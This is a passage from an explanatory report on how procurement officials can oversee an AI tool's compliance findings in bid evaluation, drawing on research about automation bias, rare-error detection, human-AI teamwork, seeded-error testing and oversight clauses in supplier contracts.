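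Whether reviewers override a recommendation also depends on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias mostly uses diagnosis, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it, while research on algorithm aversion mostly uses predictions of what somebody will do. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will miss court, for example, and people tend to overrate their own forecasts. By this reasoning, evaluators would trust the AI too much on certificates and too little on whether a bidder can deliver.

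Hotline screeners also make predictions, though, and they did quite well, probably because their tool had broken down and the correct records were still on another screen. Bail judges had to predict better than an algorithm that was working normally, mostly from a report they read before a hearing of less than five minutes. People seem to be much better at noticing that a tool is using wrong data than at improving on its predictions when the data are right.

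The screeners were helped by a second source of information, years of doing the job unaided and the knowledge that a child was at risk. Laboratory participants usually lack these advantages. Laboratory tools are also wrong far more often than any tool an agency would buy, which changes how people respond to them. But the screeners' success came from one office with one kind of fault, when staff still remembered working without the tool, so it would be optimistic to expect the same from evaluators hired five years after the city bought its software.

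### Spending the extra effort where it pays

Every forcing design takes time. A 30-second pause on all 1,000 findings would add more than eight hours to a review that the official has four hours to complete. A pause is also wasted if there is nothing to think about, so the software might as well show the bid's own text during it.

Having reviewers judge a finding before they see the tool's answer is a better use of the same time, provided the city reserves this for findings where a mistake does serious harm. If 30 findings could exclude a bidder and each takes three minutes to check this way, the checks would take an hour and a half. If reviewers reopened the document whenever they disagreed with the tool, as with second checks, they would wrongly change fewer correct findings. For other findings, the city could use a signal like the traffic light, with accept and change buttons that take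 equal effort.

That leaves two and a half hours for the other 970 findings, or about nine seconds each instead of 14. The city would have to give the official more time or accept, as Lobel would, that nobody reads most of the routine findings.

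## Workload, rare errors and testing oversight in use

An official can read a finding in nine seconds but can't check it in that time. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking all 1,000 findings in the boiler tender would take 33 hours and 20 minutes. An official with four hours can check only 120. Source links and better override screens don't help with findings that nobody opens, so the city has to decide which ones to open.

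### Choosing what to check

A random 120 findings would contain only about 5 of the 40 wrong ones, so the city should start with the highest stakes, as with second checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of how much checking is worthwhile, which borrows from the theory of searching for hidden objects. Let *q* be the chance that a finding is wrong, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, and *L* the extra minutes that an error costs if it comes to light later. The first minute of checking has a chance of roughly q/κ of exposing an error and saving *L* minutes, so checking pays only when

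q > κ/L

Above that limit, the best time to spend on a finding is κ ln(qL/κ) minutes.

Suppose κ is 2 minutes and the tool is wrong 4% of the time. If a wrongful exclusion would take up 600 extra minutes of the city's time, the limit is 0.33%. The tool's error rate is above that, so the reviewer should spend about five minutes checking the finding. For a mistake about a minor preference that would take up 40 extra minutes, the limit rises to 5%, and the reviewer should not check the finding.

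Lijo also calculates how much evidence a buyer needs before it stops checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit, the buyer needs a run of consecutive audits that find no mistake, and the length of that run is about 3 divided by the limit. For the exclusions, that is about 900 findings.

The city should still keep some time for findings that look harmless. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the US food benefits programme. When the AI caught every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 reached it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. The difference comes from errors the AI never flags, though its size depends on the simulation's assumptions.

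### How rare errors escape notice

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants in that study missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

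Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers in that work from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

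The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But people probably try harder with apparently real patients, which should have made the gap smaller. Evans and colleagues think that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one and stop searching sooner. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

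The effect did not appear in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, perhaps because the task was easy. But *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports very poor detection of extremely rare items across millions of trials in an airport-screening phone game.

A more accurate tool may therefore get worse supervision. If the rates from Wolfe's laboratory applied to compliance findings, a tool that was wrong 10% of the time would make 100 mistakes in the boiler tender, and reviewers would catch 84% of them and miss 16. A tool that was wrong 1% of the time would make 10 mistakes, and reviewers would catch 70% of them and miss 3. The city should still prefer the more accurate tool because fewer mistakes would get past review, but it shouldn't assume that a detection rate measured when errors were common will hold once they are rare.

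Reading findings is different from searching pictures, so the size of the effect in procurement is a guess. Lijo's experiment gives some evidence from text, though the reviewer was an AI model. When Lijo told the model that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. An evaluator who has seen 300 correct findings in a row might become overconfident in a similar way.

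### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer's value also depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A negative value means the combination did worse.

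| The combination compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

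In one study covered by the meta-analysis, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

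Compliance findings are decision tasks. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, as in bid evaluation. An experienced evaluator with time to open the annex may well be more accurate than the tool, so the two together could do better than either alone. With only nine seconds per finding, the same evaluator is probably less accurate than the tool, and the average result suggests that their changes would make the results worse.

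Later work supports the overall result but does not settle why it occurs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems were easier to work with. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, ran a second analysis, limited to generative AI, of 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

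Only 171 of those results apply to the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Lobel's proposal to divide the work. That finding is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

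Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave participants few ways to learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. The studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Procurement reviewers also rarely get feedback unless a bidder complains.

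### Losing the skill to check

A short experiment can't show what happens to evaluators after five years of correcting drafts. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't cover learning or skill retention. Bainbridge's warning that unpractised skills fade therefore remains plausible for bid evaluation, but there is no figure for how fast this happens.

American airport security screeners who haven't screened for 15 consecutive days must complete a return-to-duty programme, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). A city could take a similar precaution by having each evaluator assess one old tender a year without the AI tool. This would give them practice, and falling scores would show the city that it was losing the expertise its oversight depends on. New staff could evaluate several tenders unaided before they see their first AI draft.

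### Acceptance trials with real users

The acceptance test that Abbasi and colleagues recommend can show how many wrong findings evaluators correct. It would also let the city compare the errors made by the tool alone, the errors made by staff without the tool, and the errors left after staff review the tool's findings. If the last figure isn't the lowest, the review step needs to change before the tool goes live.

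The trial should resemble an ordinary week. Evaluators should have their usual deadline, and the share of wrong findings should be realistic, because people who see errors constantly will probably catch a larger share of them. At an error rate of 4%, a trial with 60 wrong findings needs 1,500 findings in total, which six evaluators could cover by reviewing 250 each.

Suppose they correct 45 of the 60. The detection rate is 75%, but another 60 errors would have given a somewhat different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

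[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 errors in a trial, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 63% to 84%. The trial would be good evidence that they catch more than half of the errors, but weak evidence that they catch more than 70%. If they catch 180 of 240, the interval narrows to between 69% and 80%. This interval may be too narrow if many of the errors have the same cause, such as one unreadable annex, because those errors don't provide independent evidence.

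### Planting known errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers stay careful after an acceptance trial by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in their work and seeing whether they catch them. The trial itself can't show this. Airports have used this method for years in threat image projection, in which software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected item, the system immediately reports whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

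Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through in almost 1,200 covert tests. This is good evidence that planted errors can be used to measure real vigilance, at least in baggage screening.

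Scoring one person fairly requires many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images. An evaluator who sees 20 planted errors in each tender would need about 20 tenders to reach that number, so a city should use the combined results to judge its review process, not individual evaluators.

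In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to use the same kind of test on the people who review their AI agents' work. They cite airport screening, and also American clinical laboratories, which face sanctions if they don't process samples with known but undisclosed results. They also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

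In a tender, the software could change a correct "met" to "missing", or the reverse, record what the reviewer did, and then restore the original. Somebody has to confirm the original finding first. Otherwise, with an error rate of 4%, about one planted error in 25 would turn a wrong finding into a right one, and a reviewer who accepted it would appear to have missed something. The best models for planted errors are mistakes the tool has actually made. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, according to a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger that Buser and colleagues cite.

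Test results also have to reach someone who uses them. GAO found that some American airports did not report test data between 2009 and 2014, and that the agency in charge did not systematically analyse the results for national trends.

### Blind re-review and override rates

To estimate how many real errors remain, which planted errors don't show, the city can give a random sample of finished findings to a second evaluator who sees neither the tool's answer nor the reviewer's. Real errors are scarce, so a sample of 200 findings would give only a rough estimate of how often the reviewer catches them. It would contain about 8 findings that the tool got wrong, and if the reviewer had corrected 4 of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 22% to 78%. Checking the sample would also take ten hours at three minutes per finding.

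Finding the reviewer's false overrides takes much less work, because they are all among the findings that the reviewer changed. In the original example, the reviewer changes about 30 findings, which a second evaluator could check in an hour and a half. About 20 would be real corrections and 10 would be new mistakes.

The city can combine this with the planted errors. If reviewers caught 50% of the planted errors and corrected 20 real ones, the tool probably made about 20/0.5 = 40 mistakes, of which 20 remain. This works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they were easier and reviewers caught 75% of them, the city would estimate about 27 mistakes and believe that only 7 remained.

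An override rate can't provide any of this information alone. In terms of the tool's error rate *e*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*, it equals

e·d + (1−e)·f

Suppose the rate falls from 3% to 1.5% in the tool's first year. Two quite different explanations fit.

| | Tool's error rate | Detection rate | False override rate | Findings changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
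| First month | 4% | 50% | 1% | 30 | 30 |
| A year later, if the tool has improved | 1% | 50% | 1% | 15 | 15 |
| A year later, if reviewers have stopped looking | 4% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 15 | 35 |

A manager who saw only the override rate might think the system was working well in both cases. The rate is still worth tracking because it takes no extra work, and a sudden change is a good reason to test reviewers with planted errors. Setting a target for the rate would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by changing findings at random.

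### Objections to planting errors in live tenders

The most serious objection is that a planted error could cost a company the contract. Software can withhold the file from the committee until it has corrected every planted error. Evans and colleagues took a similar precaution by blocking their inserted cases from any official interpretation. But correcting the error doesn't undo its effect on the reviewer's opinion. An evaluator who spent a morning believing that a company had no insurance might score its staffing plan more harshly that afternoon.

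Planted errors also put false statements about real bidders into a procurement record. A losing company that found "certificate missing" in the log would have an obvious argument for its protest, even if the next entry explained the test. If most of the planted errors happened to fall in one company's bid, that company could complain of unequal treatment. Airports and hospitals don't have this problem, because the cases they check aren't competing with each other.

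Staff may also object to being tested. The radiologists Evans and colleagues tested had given written consent, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Airport screeners know the system measures them, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. If a city tested its staff secretly, or used a handful of results against one of them, staff would probably stop cooperating and stop writing honest comments in the log.

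A better reason to tolerate planted errors than measurement alone is that they make errors less rare, and immediate feedback reminds reviewers that the tool can be wrong. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, planting errors in another 2% of findings triples the number of errors reviewers see. This may help them detect real errors too, though perhaps only those that resemble the planted ones. Each planted error also takes time away from real work.

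As a compromise, the city could plant errors in copies of closed tenders and mix these copies into the normal queue. This could not harm a live bidder, and it would let the city test judgements as well as compliance findings. Some evaluators would recognise an old tender, so the city should change names and dates. If it does plant errors in live tenders, the city would be wise to get legal advice first, tell staff and bidders in general terms about the practice, and plant errors only in compliance findings that nobody will consult when scoring quality.

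### Contract terms for oversight

Abbasi and colleagues do not propose thresholds or penalties for their contract clauses. The figures below are examples for the boiler city, which would have to set its own figures after a pilot.

| Term | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance trial with the city's own evaluators at normal workload | They correct at least 45 of 60 wrong findings and wrongly change at most 1% of correct ones | The city withholds payment, and may cancel after a second failure |
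| Errors left after review, in the same trial | Fewer than the tool leaves alone and fewer than staff leave without it | The city doesn't use the tool for that type of finding |
| Planted errors in use | Reviewers catch at least 39 of every 60 | The city cuts the workload at once, and the supplier must fix any fault in the interface within 30 days |
| Tool's error rate in a blind sample of 500 findings | Fewer than 30 wrong findings | The supplier refunds part of the fee, and staff check every finding of the affected type |
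| Model or interface update | The new version passes the acceptance trial | The old version stays in use |
| Test functions and log export | Both work throughout the contract | The city withholds the monthly fee until they do |

The thresholds have to allow for chance. A tool with a true error rate of 4%, as promised, would still produce 30 or more wrong findings in about 2% of such samples. Reviewers with a true detection rate of 75% would fall below 39 out of 60 about 3% of the time. The same reviewers would fail the stricter acceptance trial more than 40% of the time, so a supplier should aim well above the pass mark, or the two sides should agree on a larger trial.

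The city or its auditors should choose the planted errors, because a supplier benefits from easy ones. The cap on false overrides is also necessary, because without it a supplier could raise the detection rate by putting a warning on every finding.

A supplier can't fairly be expected to guarantee what the city's staff will catch however many findings they have to review. The contract should therefore state the workload at which the thresholds apply, for example no more than 120 findings per reviewer in four hours, and provide for checking the event log to see whether the city kept to it. If the city gives one official 1,000 findings to review in four hours, the supplier owes nothing for the errors that official misses.
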